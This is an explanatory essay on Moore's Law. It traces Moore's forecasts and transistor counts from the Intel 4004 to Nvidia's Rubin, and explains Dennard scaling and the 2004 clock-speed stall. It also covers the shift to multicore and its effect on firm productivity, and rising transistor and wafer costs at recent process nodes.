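# Moore's Law: its history, its likely end, and whether engineering progress slows when transistors stop shrinking

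## What Moore predicted and how chips have followed it

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years at little or no extra cost. Gordon Moore, a chemist who helped found the American chip makers Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel, published the first version in 1965. Despite the name, no physical principle requires the doubling. Engineers have achieved it by making transistors smaller, chips larger and layouts tighter, and between 1971 and 2024 they raised the number of components on leading chips about ninety-million-fold.

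### Transistors, wafers and nodes

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. Computers calculate and store data using huge numbers of these switches wired together. In early electronics, workers placed and attached every component by hand. An integrated circuit, or chip, avoids this work because manufacturers form its transistors, resistors and wiring on one piece of silicon.

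In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Brooks compares chip manufacturing to printing. A machine projects patterns of light onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, while gases react with the lit surface and lay down material in some places or etch it away in others. Each wafer carries many copies of the circuit, and the manufacturer cuts it into pieces called dies. Misaligned patterns and impurities spoil some copies, and the share that works is called the yield. Because the whole pattern prints at once, a circuit of a thousand components takes about as long to make as a circuit of ten.

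Digital circuits tolerate shrinking unusually well because a switch only has to indicate yes or no. Brooks compares it to a pile of sand on a table. If you take away half the sand, anyone can still see whether there is a pile. Chips are flat, so doubling the components in a given area means shrinking each one to 1/√2, or 71%, of its former length and width. Over 25 doublings, manufacturing equipment has to become only about 5,800 times more precise to fit 33.5 million times as many components in the same area.

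A process node is one generation of this manufacturing technology. Nodes have names such as "5 nanometre" (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), but these no longer match the size of any part of the transistor. A 5-nanometre chip has one gate every 48 nanometres and one wire every 36, according to *Moore on Moore*, The Chip Letter's essay on the law's history.

### The 1965 article

Moore was running research at Fairchild when the trade magazine *Electronics* asked for a forecast of the next ten years. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, built the answer on cost. Let C be the cost of making and packaging one circuit, N the number of components on it and Y the yield. Then:

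cost per component = C / (N × Y)

When the number of components, N, is small, adding more hardly lowers the yield, Y, and the cost per component falls almost in proportion because the same silicon and package serve more components. When N is large, one defect anywhere ruins the whole circuit, so Y drops quickly and the cost per component rises again. The cost per component is lowest at some N in between.

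In a simple model in which defects land at random, Y = e^(−N/N₀), where N₀ is the average number of components per defect. The cost per component is then lowest at N = N₀. Halving the density of defects doubles N₀, so the chip with the lowest cost per component has twice as many components, and if C has not changed, each of them costs half as much. Better manufacturing therefore moves the minimum towards bigger circuits and lower costs per component at the same time, which is the pattern Moore saw in the data.

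Moore put the cheapest size in 1965 at about 50 components. It had been about 10 in 1962, as Tuomi noted in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). For 1970 Moore expected about 1,000, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component. (Twenty times the components at a tenth of the cost each makes the whole chip twice as expensive, so even the original forecast allowed for some extra cost.)

Moore's famous extrapolation came from a different graph, which plotted components per circuit against the year on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. Brooks counts only five points on it: one component in 1959, then 8, 16, 32 and 64 for the years 1962 to 1965. Moore extended the line for another ten years. Ten doublings multiply by 1,024, and 64 × 1,024 is 65,536, which became the forecast of 65,000 components by 1975. The two graphs do not quite agree, since going from 50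 to 1,000 in five years takes only 4.3 doublings, but the difference is small for a rough forecast. The Chip Letter recounts a bolder forecast from a 1964 conference, where Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer within ten years. Moore was in the audience and thought this ridiculous.

Moore spent much of the rest of the article on whether such a chip could be built. He calculated that, with the tolerances already in use, each component needed a square two thousandths of an inch on a side, so 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch. He thought raising the yield would take engineering effort but no new science. He also thought heat was manageable, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component, and smaller components could run faster on the same power per unit area. This last point is an early version of Dennard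 scaling, which stopped holding in the mid-2000s.

Two other remarks in the article have aged well. Moore exempted large-value capacitors and inductors from the forecast because they need volume to store energy. He also thought it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller circuits, packaged separately and then connected. For most of the next fifty years the industry made more progress by putting everything on one chip, but the largest processors of 2026 are a partial return to Moore's idea.

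### 1975, and the 18 months

Ten years later, when Moore was at Intel and had data to check, he split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold on the yearly doubling rule, by cause in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). The area of the largest chips had grown by a factor of about 20, and finer lines and spaces had raised density by a factor of 32. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning layouts that used less of the surface for insulation and wiring and more for working components.

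In the first sixteen years of Moore's Law, the number of components on a chip doubled sixteen times. Larger chips accounted for 4.3 of those doublings, finer features for 5 and cleverer design for 6.6. Shrinking therefore supplied less than a third of the growth, though people usually describe Moore's Law as a story of shrinking.

The split also led Moore to expect a slowdown. Designers had almost run out of wasted space, and cleverness could add perhaps another factor of four. Larger chips and finer features alone had given 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that the rate might settle at a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and this became the lasting version of his forecast. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast, adds that the newer data included more microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than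 memory chips.

Moore later said that there had been nine doublings in the decade, not the ten he had predicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015). The Los Angeles Times article also credits the name "Moore's Law" to Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech.

Moore never said the doubling takes 18 months, although many people know the law that way. In an interview that The Chip Letter quotes, he attributes the figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House reasoned that computer performance should double in 18 months because the number of transistors doubled every two years and each transistor was also getting faster. This works if transistor speed doubles every six years, because 1/24 + 1/72 = 1/18 (all in months). Tuomi's objection that clock speeds rose too slowly in the 1980s to yield 18 months seems wrong on Tuomi's own data, in which desktop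 clock speeds grew about fourfold in the first decade, a doubling every five years. The weak point in House's rule is the assumption that performance equals the number of transistors multiplied by their speed. Intel's ratings of its processors, in millions of instructions per second, took somewhat more than three years to double.

### Four quantities under one name

By the 1990s people were using "Moore's Law" for at least four different quantities:

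| What doubles (or halves) | How to work it out |
| --- | --- |
| Transistors per chip | density × area of silicon |
| Transistor density | transistors per square millimetre |
| Cost per transistor | cost of a finished wafer ÷ working transistors on it |
| Computer speed | operations per second on a given task |

Transistor count, density, cost and speed moved roughly together for long stretches, so few people distinguished them, but they can change independently. The count can rise while density stays the same if manufacturers make bigger chips or join several into one. Density can rise without making transistors any cheaper if the price of a wafer rises just as fast, and whether this has been happening since about 2012 is disputed. Speed can also stall while the count keeps rising. In the mid-2000s, heat stopped clock speeds from increasing, and designers used the extra transistors to add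 processors that work in parallel.

Prices show that the gap is older than that. Tuomi collected the studies available around 1990 and found that the price of computing, adjusted for quality, had been falling by 20 to 30% a year. A price that falls at that rate halves in roughly two to three years. (Tuomi's own conversion, 32 to 45 months, is somewhat too slow, but either way the answer is well short of the 18 months that politicians and economists were then quoting.)

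### The count from 1971 to 2026

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors (Tuomi, citing Intel's website, gives 2,250). Nvidia's Blackwell AI processor, presented in 2024, has 208 billion. That is about 90 million times as many, or 26.4 doublings in 53 years, which is almost exactly one every two years. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) also gives a doubling time of about 24 months for the forty years up to its review.

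This is a remarkable result for a forecast that began with a handful of points. But Blackwell is two chips. The optics of the printing machine limit a single die to a little over 800 square millimetres, a maximum called the reticle limit. NVIDIA states that both of Blackwell's dies are at this limit, and that a link carrying ten terabytes a second joins them so that software can treat them as one processor. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives transistor counts and areas for four generations, enough to work out the density. For Rubin, Blackwell's successor, the count comes from NVIDIA and the approximate area from HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026).

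| Nvidia chip | Transistors | Silicon area | Transistors per mm² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volta | 21 billion | 815 mm² | 26 million |
| Ampere | 54 billion | 826 mm² | 65 million |
| Hopper | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 million |
| Blackwell | 208 billion | about 1,600 mm² (two dies) | 130 million |
| Rubin | 336 billion | about 1,600 mm² (two dies) | 210 million |

From Hopper to Blackwell, the transistor count rose by a factor of 2.6 but density by only 1.3. The comparison is slightly unfair because Nvidia made Blackwell on a variant of Hopper's process. Hopper to Rubin, 2022 to 2026, is a better test because Rubin moved to a newer node. Over those four years the count rose by a factor of 4.2, just over two doublings, which matches Moore's two-year schedule. Density rose by a factor of 2.1, or one doubling in a little over three and a half years. The other doubling in the count came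 from adding a second die. Nvidia can go to four dies and then eight, but each step needs twice the silicon, so it does little to lower the cost per transistor.

This makes surprisingly little difference to the long record. A single Rubin die holds 168 billion transistors, which is 26.1 doublings above the 4004 in 55 years, or one every 2.1 years. The last four years barely affect an average over half a century, which is a reason to distrust such averages as evidence that nothing has changed.

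Nvidia announced Rubin in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). AMD lists a close rival, the MI455X, with 320 billion transistors and a launch date of July 23, 2026. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* puts the increase in transistors over the previous generation at 72%. The MI455X also consists of several dies, some made on a 2-nanometre process and others on a 3-nanometre one.

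The American company Cerebras makes the largest chip, using nearly a whole wafer for one processor instead of cutting the wafer into many chips. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026) reports that the current model, the WSE-3 Turbo, has four trillion transistors on 46,225 square millimetres. Moore's cost curve implies that such a chip should be impractical, since every wafer has defects. To work around them, Cerebras includes spare cores and wiring so that the chip can shut off faulty parts and route data past them.

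Cerebras is also a useful check on the Nvidia figures, because its chips already use the whole wafer and cannot grow in area. Its first chip, in 2019, had 1.2 trillion transistors, according to MIT Technology Review's *The world's biggest chip is bigger than an iPad* (2019). Going from 1.2 to 4 trillion in seven years is a doubling every four years, close to what the Nvidia densities give. The latest chip, the Turbo, has the same transistor count and the same 5-nanometre node as the chip it replaces, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Yet its peak arithmetic rate doubled, from 125 to 250 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second), according to ServeTheHome's table.

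### A shared target

The doublings came so regularly partly because everybody planned for them. Brooks describes how this worked in memory chips, whose capacity usually quadrupled with each generation. When a chip held 16,384 bits, every manufacturer knew that the next would hold 65,536 and roughly when customers would expect it. A manufacturer without samples by then lost the business. Computer designers could plan a machine around parts that did not exist yet, because they knew how much memory would fit on a board in two years.

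The industry put this schedule in writing as the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), drawn up by experts from chip companies around the world. Tuomi found that the 2001 edition defined Moore's Law as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term forecasts for microprocessors on a doubling every three years. Brooks recalls that the memory makers also agreed on when to slow the pace slightly.

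In 2016 the industry stopped using the doubling as its roadmap's benchmark and began planning from what phones, data centres and other uses would need. According to MIT Technology Review, the last ITRS edition, dated 2015, forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because going further would no longer be economical. The density of Nvidia's chips doubled between 2022 and 2026, which suggests the forecast was too pessimistic. Forecasts of the end have often been wrong. The Intel engineer Mark Bohr used to joke that the end of Moore's Law was always ten years away, according to The Chip Letter.

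### Was there ever a law?

Tuomi argues that Moore's Law was never valid and that people kept changing it to fit the data. In 1965 Moore wrote about the chip with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 the law described the most complex chip that anyone could make. In a 1979 paper, Moore called the curve a limit, with most of Intel's products falling ten to a thousand times below it. Later versions of the law were about speed and price.

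The evidence for the 1975 success is also shaky. Moore's main example was a 16,384-bit memory device that Intel was about to introduce and soon withdrew. Tuomi notes that Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but then calculated as if it had 64,000. Intel's main processor of that year, the 8080, had 4,500 transistors. The choice of dates can also affect the trend. A 16-kilobit memory chip belongs in 1976 by the date it went on sale and perhaps in 1983 by the date its sales peaked, and shifting a chip by a few years can make an uneven trend look straight.

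Tuomi's argument is persuasive about the history, but less so about the doubling. Tuomi fitted trends to Intel's processors and got doubling times that do look irregular: about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. But in the same data, a two-year doubling from 1971 predicts only about 10 million more transistors than the 42 million in the Pentium 4 of 2000, which is very close for a 29-year extrapolation. An 18-month doubling overshoots by 1.4 billion. Transistor counts caught up with the two-year trend at the end largely because Intel had moved memory onto the processor, so Tuomi can fairly answer that the later chips were a different kind of product.

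The comparison of the 4004 with Blackwell has the same weakness, since it sets a small general-purpose processor beside a very large specialised one. Ending the series in 2026 with a single Rubin die gives a doubling time of 2.1 years, and ending it with the Cerebras wafer gives 1.8, so the two-year figure is fairly robust over half a century. Over a decade or less, the result can vary widely with the choice of chip, and anyone who declares Moore's Law alive or dead based on a few recent products should say which of the four quantities they mean.

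### Two claims that Moore did not make

Moore forecast how many components would fit on a chip and what they would cost. Others have drawn much larger conclusions from his forecast.

The tractability claim is that every engineering problem becomes solvable in practice after enough doublings of computing power. It is appealing because people could solve a problem by waiting, without understanding it any better. Suppose a calculation would take a thousand years on today's computer. If speed doubles every two years, a new machine twenty years from now will need a year for it, and one built seventeen years later will need a day. Tuomi observed in 2002 that long-range planners had often assumed something like this, treating computing capacity as practically free and technical possibilities as unlimited.

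The slowdown claim is that engineering progress in general slows once transistors stop shrinking. A passage from MIT Technology Review, reproduced in Slashdot's *We're Not Prepared For the End of Moore's Law*, comes close to making this claim. It traces almost every technology people care about, from cheap laptops to GPS, back to Moore's prediction, along with recent advances in AI and genetic medicine. It then raises the question of what happens when Moore's Law ends.

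These are separate claims, and evidence for one can count against the other. If more computing power hardly helps in some fields, the tractability claim is false, and the end of the doublings would hardly slow those fields. The slowdown claim can also be false for a field that depends heavily on cheaper computing, because computing may keep getting cheaper after transistors stop shrinking, through better chip designs, better algorithms or more chips.

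## Processor clock speeds stop rising in the mid-2000s

A processor's clock is a signal that ticks at a steady rate and sets the pace of the processor's work. One gigahertz is a billion ticks a second. Clock speeds rose along with transistor counts for three decades, then levelled off at 3 to 4 gigahertz around 2004, while the number of transistors per chip kept doubling. This was the first part of chip scaling to stop. It is a good natural experiment for testing whether engineering progress slows when transistors stop shrinking, because the change was abrupt, affected nearly everyone who used a computer and surprised even Intel. The experiment is imperfect because transistors kept shrinking, and only the speed gains that used to come with shrinking stopped.

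### Dennard scaling

Nine years after Moore's remark about heat in smaller circuits, IBM engineers worked out the conditions under which it holds. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) proposed dividing a transistor's voltages and all its lengths, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, by the same factor k, and multiplying the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. Because the electric field is voltage divided by distance, this keeps the field the same at every point, and the small transistor behaves like the large one.

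To see what happens to power, let C be the capacitance of a transistor and its wiring (the charge needed to raise their voltage by one volt), V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Each switch uses energy proportional to C × V², so:

power per transistor ∝ C × V² × f

Capacitance (C) is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulation. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k. The delay of a circuit is the charge it has to move, C × V, divided by the current. Capacitance, voltage and current all fall by k, so the delay does too, and the clock can run k times faster. Power per transistor is proportional to C × V² × clock frequency, so it changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, power per unit area stays constant, a relationship known as Dennard scaling.

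If the voltage stays fixed while the clock still speeds up by a factor of k, each transistor uses as much power as before, since (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, but there are k² times as many transistors.

| Quantity | Voltage shrinks by k | Voltage stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per unit area | × k² | × k² |
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ k | ÷ k |
| Clock frequency | × k | × k |
| Power per transistor | ÷ k² | unchanged |
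| Power per unit area | unchanged | × k² |

Each generation of chips usually shrinks transistor dimensions by a factor of k = 1.4, so with a fixed voltage, power per unit area doubles every generation and is 32 times as high after five. Under Dennard scaling, a new generation has twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, so it does about 2.8 times as much switching for the same power. With a fixed voltage, it does only 1.4 times as much switching for that power.

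The IBM team tested the rule by building transistors at two sizes, with k = 5. The insulating layer was 100 nanometres thick in the larger transistor and 20 nanometres thick in the smaller one. When the engineers plotted the smaller transistor's current and voltage on scales five times finer, the curves nearly matched those of the larger one. They also found two exceptions to the rule. Scaled-down wires were thinner and so had higher resistance, and a signal took as long to cross them as it had before. The current that leaks through a transistor when it is off did not follow the rule at all. This leakage mattered mainly for memory chips in 1974, but thirty years later it ended Dennard scaling.

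### Thirty years of heat

The industry did not follow the rule for much of this time. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, plots the supply voltages of microprocessors since the mid-1980s. Chip makers kept the voltage at 5 volts while features shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5, because new chips had to work with existing systems. By the k² rule, a fourfold shrink at a fixed voltage raises power per unit area 16-fold. Chip makers managed this increase by switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current almost only while it is changing state. The switch cut a processor's power about tenfold.

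From the mid-1990s, voltage fell in step with transistor size, at roughly 10 volts per micrometre, from 5 volts to about 1.3 at the 130-nanometre node. Power per unit area should then have stopped rising, but Horowitz and colleagues found a 30-fold increase, mainly because designers doubled clock frequencies each generation while transistors became only 1.4 times faster. Designers achieved the extra speed by dividing the work into shorter steps, which left less to complete in each clock cycle.

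These shorter steps use a lot of energy. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a study by an American expert committee, estimates that if Intel's 486 and Pentium 4 processors were made with the same manufacturing technology, the Pentium 4 would be about 6 times as fast and use 23 times as much power. So when the voltage stopped falling, processors were already producing most of the heat that cooling could remove. Horowitz (2014) puts the limit at around 100 watts for a processor with a cheap heatsink and a fan quiet enough for an office, and the National Research Council puts the limit of air cooling at 130 watts.

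### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a certain level, the threshold voltage. Below this level, an energy barrier inside the transistor holds the electrons back, but never all of them. Heat gives electrons a spread of energies, and the share with enough energy to cross falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher:

leakage ∝ e^(−threshold voltage / thermal voltage)

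The thermal voltage depends only on temperature and two physical constants, and at room temperature it is about 26 millivolts. Cutting the current tenfold therefore requires lowering the gate voltage by at least 26 × ln 10, or about 60 millivolts, however small the transistor is. Real transistors need more, because the gate controls the barrier imperfectly and chips run above room temperature. The National Research Council gives about 100 millivolts as a working figure.

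A rough calculation with its numbers shows how quickly leakage becomes a problem as the threshold voltage falls. At the former threshold of 800 millivolts, a chip with 100 million transistors, each one micrometre wide, leaks about a millionth of an amp in total. At 200 millivolts it leaks one amp, and at 100 millivolts ten. With no threshold at all it would leak 100 amps. At a supply of one volt, that leakage alone would produce 100 watts of heat, as much as a desktop processor's cooling system can remove.

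Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold makes a chip slower, because the current through a transistor that is on depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Designers therefore had to balance leakage against switching power. Horowitz and colleagues report that a chip uses the least total power for a given speed when leakage is about 30% of switching power. Designers in the early 2000s thus accepted some of the heavy leakage in their chips because avoiding it would have used more energy elsewhere.

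Cooling would help, since the thermal voltage is proportional to absolute temperature, but to keep everything in proportion the temperature would also have to fall by a factor of k. Starting from room temperature, the first generation would need to run at about −59 °C and the second at −120 °C. The National Research Council judged that refrigeration usually uses more power than it saves. Switches made of new materials such as carbon nanotubes or graphene have the same 60-millivolt limit if they work by raising and lowering a barrier, and at the smallest sizes electrons also tunnel through barriers.

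*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code, argues that without Dennard scaling, adding transistors eventually melts the chip. This is true if every transistor stays busy and the clock keeps speeding up. Since the mid-2000s, chip makers have kept adding transistors by holding clock speeds roughly steady and leaving parts of the chip idle at any given moment.

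### From 10 gigahertz to two cores

Intel launched the Pentium 4 in November 2000 at 1.4 gigahertz. In spring 2002 it demonstrated a chip running at 4 gigahertz and said the technology could reach 10. As the MIT researcher Thompson recounts in *Moore's Law goes Multicore*, Intel first delayed the 4-gigahertz product and then dropped it. In 2004 the company cancelled Tejas and Jayhawk, its next single-core designs, and on October 14 it announced that it would put its resources into chips with two processors. It released the first, the Pentium D, in May 2005, and AMD released its own in August. One Intel employee told Thompson that neither Intel nor Microsoft had wanted the change and that physics had forced it.

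A multicore chip has several processors, called cores. Two slow cores can do more work than one fast core on the same power, because power use rises faster than speed. In Intel's designs from the 486 to the Pentium 4, power use grew in proportion to performance raised to the exponent 1.73, after a National Research Council committee factored out improvements in manufacturing. At that rate, a core with half the performance needs only 30% of the power, so two of them match the original core's total output on 60% of its power.

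The catch is that software has to divide its work between the cores. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and the rest cannot, then n cores speed up the program by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits how much extra cores can speed it up. Thompson gives figures for the statistics program Stata, whose makers rewrote it for multicore chips. The median command ran 2.7 times as fast on eight cores as on one. Logistic regression, which splits into nearly independent pieces, ran 6.5 times as fast. ARIMA, a time-series method in which each step depends on the ones before, ran only 1.2 times as fast. The median figure corresponds to a program in which 72% of the work runs in parallel. Such a program can never run more than 3.6 times as fast, however many cores it uses.

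Most software at the time was less prepared than this. Performance on a standard set of processor tests had been improving by 52% a year, doubling every 20 months. After clock speeds stopped rising, it improved by 22% a year, doubling every three and a half years. Over ten years, this difference compounds to a factor of nine. But Thompson notes that performance on tests that run entirely in parallel, such as the LINPACK benchmark for supercomputers, shows no break in its trend.

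Gains in energy efficiency slowed as well. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, found that the number of computations per unit of energy had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century. When Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD revisited the data in 2016, they found that it had doubled only about every 2.6 years since 2000. That slowdown reduced the improvement per decade from 83-fold to 14-fold.

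The observed doubling time of 2.6 years roughly fits the derivation above. If a generation lasts two years, Dennard scaling doubles efficiency every 16 months, while shrinking at a fixed voltage doubles it only every four years. Engineers still lowered voltages a little, and they replaced part of the lost improvement through better design, such as switching off idle circuits. AMD improved faster for a while, making its laptop processors 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years.

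### Did it slow down the firms that used computers?

Thompson used the switch to multicore processors to study productivity. Before 2005, every firm's software sped up whenever the firm bought new computers. Afterwards, firms whose software happened to run in parallel kept much of this benefit, while other firms lost most of it. If faster computing makes firms more productive, productivity should have grown faster in the first group than in the second.

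To measure parallelism, Thompson sent a survey to about 300 computer scientists at Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Illinois and in industry, and about a fifth responded. They rated, on a seven-point scale, how far existing programs of each type, such as databases or web browsers, ran in parallel. Finance and antivirus software scored high, while browsers and compilers (which translate code into machine instructions) scored low. Thompson then combined these ratings with telephone-survey data on the software used at 6,600 Swedish workplaces from 2001 to 2007. Each workplace's score was the unweighted average of the ratings for the types of software it used before the switch.

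Thompson measured each firm's total factor productivity, which is its sales divided by a weighted combination of its labour, capital and materials. Thompson then compared each firm's productivity growth in 2005–2007 with its growth in 2002–2003, and tested whether the change was larger where software was more parallel. Comparing each firm with itself removes fixed differences between firms. Thompson also adjusted for the number of employees, software developers and computers per employee.

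After the switch to multicore chips, productivity grew 0.75 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation of extra parallelism (the paper's conclusion gives a slightly lower range, 0.5 to 0.7). From 2001 to 2007, productivity grew 2.5 points more in the most parallel third of firms than in the least parallel third, and the entire gap opened after multicore chips arrived in 2005.

To check this result, Thompson ran a placebo test that compared growth before and after 2002, as if the switch had happened then. It showed no effect, which counts against the idea that firms with parallel software were already pulling ahead. Replacing the experts' scores with simple rankings lowered the estimate only to 0.62 points. Thompson also shuffled the labels "more parallel" and "less parallel" among the firms 10,000 times, and only 2.9% of the shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one.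 The effect remained after Thompson controlled for each industry's year-to-year changes, so booms in some industries do not alone explain it. *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), a later version of the study, also finds that firms with ill-suited software gained much less from further improvements in chips.

The case for cause and effect is fairly good, because firms had chosen their software for other reasons. Intel itself was promising 10 gigahertz, so few could have foreseen that clock speeds would stop rising. The weakest part is the measure of parallelism, which rests on perhaps 60 respondents and gives a program that runs the whole business the same weight as one that nobody uses. The ratings also describe software as it was at the time of the survey, because in a pilot the experts could not say how parallel it had been in 2004. Errors like these would normally make a real effect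 look smaller. Missing accounts are a separate concern, since only about 35% of the sample had enough data for the full analysis.

A bigger difficulty is that the comparison covers only Swedish firms that experienced the same shock, with no group for which clock speeds kept rising. A gap of 2.5 points could mean that firms with less parallel software slowed down, that firms with more parallel software sped up, or some of both. Thompson regards the estimate as a lower bound on what Moore's Law was worth to firms, because all of them still benefited from other improvements, such as larger on-chip memory. That is reasonable for a single firm but may not hold for the economy. Productivity here depends on sales, so if firms with faster software took customers from their rivals, part of the gap is a transfer that adds nothing to the economy's total.

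Productivity growth slowed in the United States and the large European countries in the mid-2000s, around when clock speeds stopped rising. Industries that use information technology heavily contributed the most to American productivity growth in 2000–2005, then reduced it in 2005–2010. But the second period includes the financial crisis, so these figures do not establish that the stall in clock speeds caused the slowdown. Thompson does not claim to have connected the results for firms to the national slowdown, and a firm's productivity is not the same as engineering progress. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, look more directly for the effect of computing in five fields.

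The study supports a modest version of the slowdown claim, that when one part of chip scaling stopped, firms that depended on it fell behind others within about two years. It provides less evidence about how long the damage lasted, since the data end in 2007, when many programmers had only begun to adapt. Stata's multicore version appeared in mid-2006, and Microsoft improved Excel's support for parallel calculation in Office 2007. DreamWorks, which had been doubling the computing power behind each new *Shrek* film, began rewriting its animation software in 2008 and made it 70% faster with Intel's help.

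DreamWorks could have done some of this earlier, because parallel computers had existed for decades. Someone at Intel told Thompson that few firms had bothered because they would have had to want the extra speed badly enough not to wait a few years for faster processors to provide it. Waiting was often sensible while clock speeds were rising, much as the tractability claim would suggest, but it left many possible improvements undone until clock speeds stopped rising.

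## The cost of a transistor and of a bit of memory since 2012

After clock speeds stopped rising, each new process node still gave customers more transistors for their money. Around 2012 several large chip designers began to complain that this was ending too. Moore's Law is partly about cost, so it can end if smaller transistors are no longer cheaper, even if engineers still know how to make them. It is hard to check whether this has happened, because the companies that know what a transistor costs to make rarely publish the figure.

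### From the wafer to the transistor

A factory's costs depend mainly on how many wafers it processes, so the cost of a transistor depends on how many working ones fit on a wafer:

cost per transistor = cost of a finished wafer / (working chips per wafer × transistors per chip)

If the yield stays the same, the denominator grows in proportion to transistor density. For example, if a wafer on a new node costs 1.5 times as much as one on the old node and density is 1.2 times as high, each transistor costs 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times as much.

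For decades, each new node usually halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed roughly constant (Flamm, 2021, *Measuring Moore's Law*). When a new node arrived every three years, the cost per transistor fell by 21% a year. In the mid-1990s the industry sped up to a node every two years, and the annual decline increased to almost 30%.

The cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon had stayed constant only because manufacturers periodically switched to larger wafers, which spread the cost of each step over more chips. The last switch, to wafers 300 millimetres across, came around 2002. The industry expected to move to 450-millimetre wafers in about 2012 but never did. According to figures that Intel showed its shareholders in 2015, the cost per square millimetre rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014. Transistors shrank so much in that time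 that each one still became 89% cheaper, a fall of about 17% a year.

Intel's figures are not very reliable, though. In 2012 the company reported that transistor costs fell by about 30% a year between 2001 and 2007. In 2015 it put the declines for those years at only 12 to 18%, which made the more recent declines look like an acceleration. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from counting the transistors on real chips to using a theoretical density, which ignores the extra space that wiring takes up.

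Delays also slow the fall in cost per transistor. Intel expected its 10-nanometre node to cut that cost by 41%, but the node arrived in late 2019, more than five years after the previous one. Even if Intel's estimate was right, the cost fell by less than 10% a year.

### Why small customers saw costs rise first

Most chip designers own no factory and pay contract manufacturers, called foundries, to make their chips. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained publicly that their costs had stopped falling or were falling more slowly. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre node and made graphics chips at 28 nanometres for five years. In 2015 Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres and would keep rising.

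Intel was reporting faster cost declines at the same time. Flamm's plausible explanation is that fixed costs had grown greatly and Intel could spread them over far more chips. A set of masks, the stencils that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip, cost $450,000 to $700,000 at the 130-nanometre node in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. The cost of designing an advanced chip rose from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014.

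A $14 million set of masks adds $2,800 to the cost of each wafer in a run of 5,000, but $28,000 in a run of 500. The latter is several times the $6,000 to $10,000 that Flamm estimates for processing a 14-nanometre wafer. Intel was selling perhaps 300 to 400 million processors a year, so masks hardly affected its costs. A company with a small order could save money by staying on an older node, even though each transistor cost more to print there. Demand for old nodes grew so much that factories using 200-millimetre wafers, a size the leading manufacturers had moved on from a decade earlier, began to expand again.

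The cost per transistor varies between chipmakers, so Moore's Law can end for the maker of a specialised sensor many years before it ends for Apple or Nvidia.

### What a 2-nanometre wafer costs

The largest foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for Apple and Nvidia. It does not comment on its prices, according to Reuters' *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*, so all the wafer prices below come from unofficial press reports.

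The reports put a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000 but disagree about the 3-nanometre wafer it replaces. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives $18,500 for the older wafer, and expects the new node to raise transistor density by about 15%. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites one report of $20,000 and another of $25,000 to $27,000. With a 15% gain in density, the choice makes a big difference:

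| Reported price of a 3-nanometre wafer | Rise to $30,000 | Change in cost per transistor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $18,500 (Tom's Hardware) | 62% | 41% higher |
| $20,000 (first report in TrendForce) | 50% | 30% higher |
| $25,000–27,000 (second report in TrendForce) | 11–20% | between 3% lower and 4% higher |

According to an article on Design & Reuse that uses the $20,000 figure, this is the first major node at which the cost per transistor rises. It may not be the first, given what Samsung said about 14 nanometres, and the cost hardly rises at the highest reported 3-nanometre price. But even in the best case in the table, shrinking cuts the cost per transistor by only 3%, whereas a new node used to cut it by nearly half.

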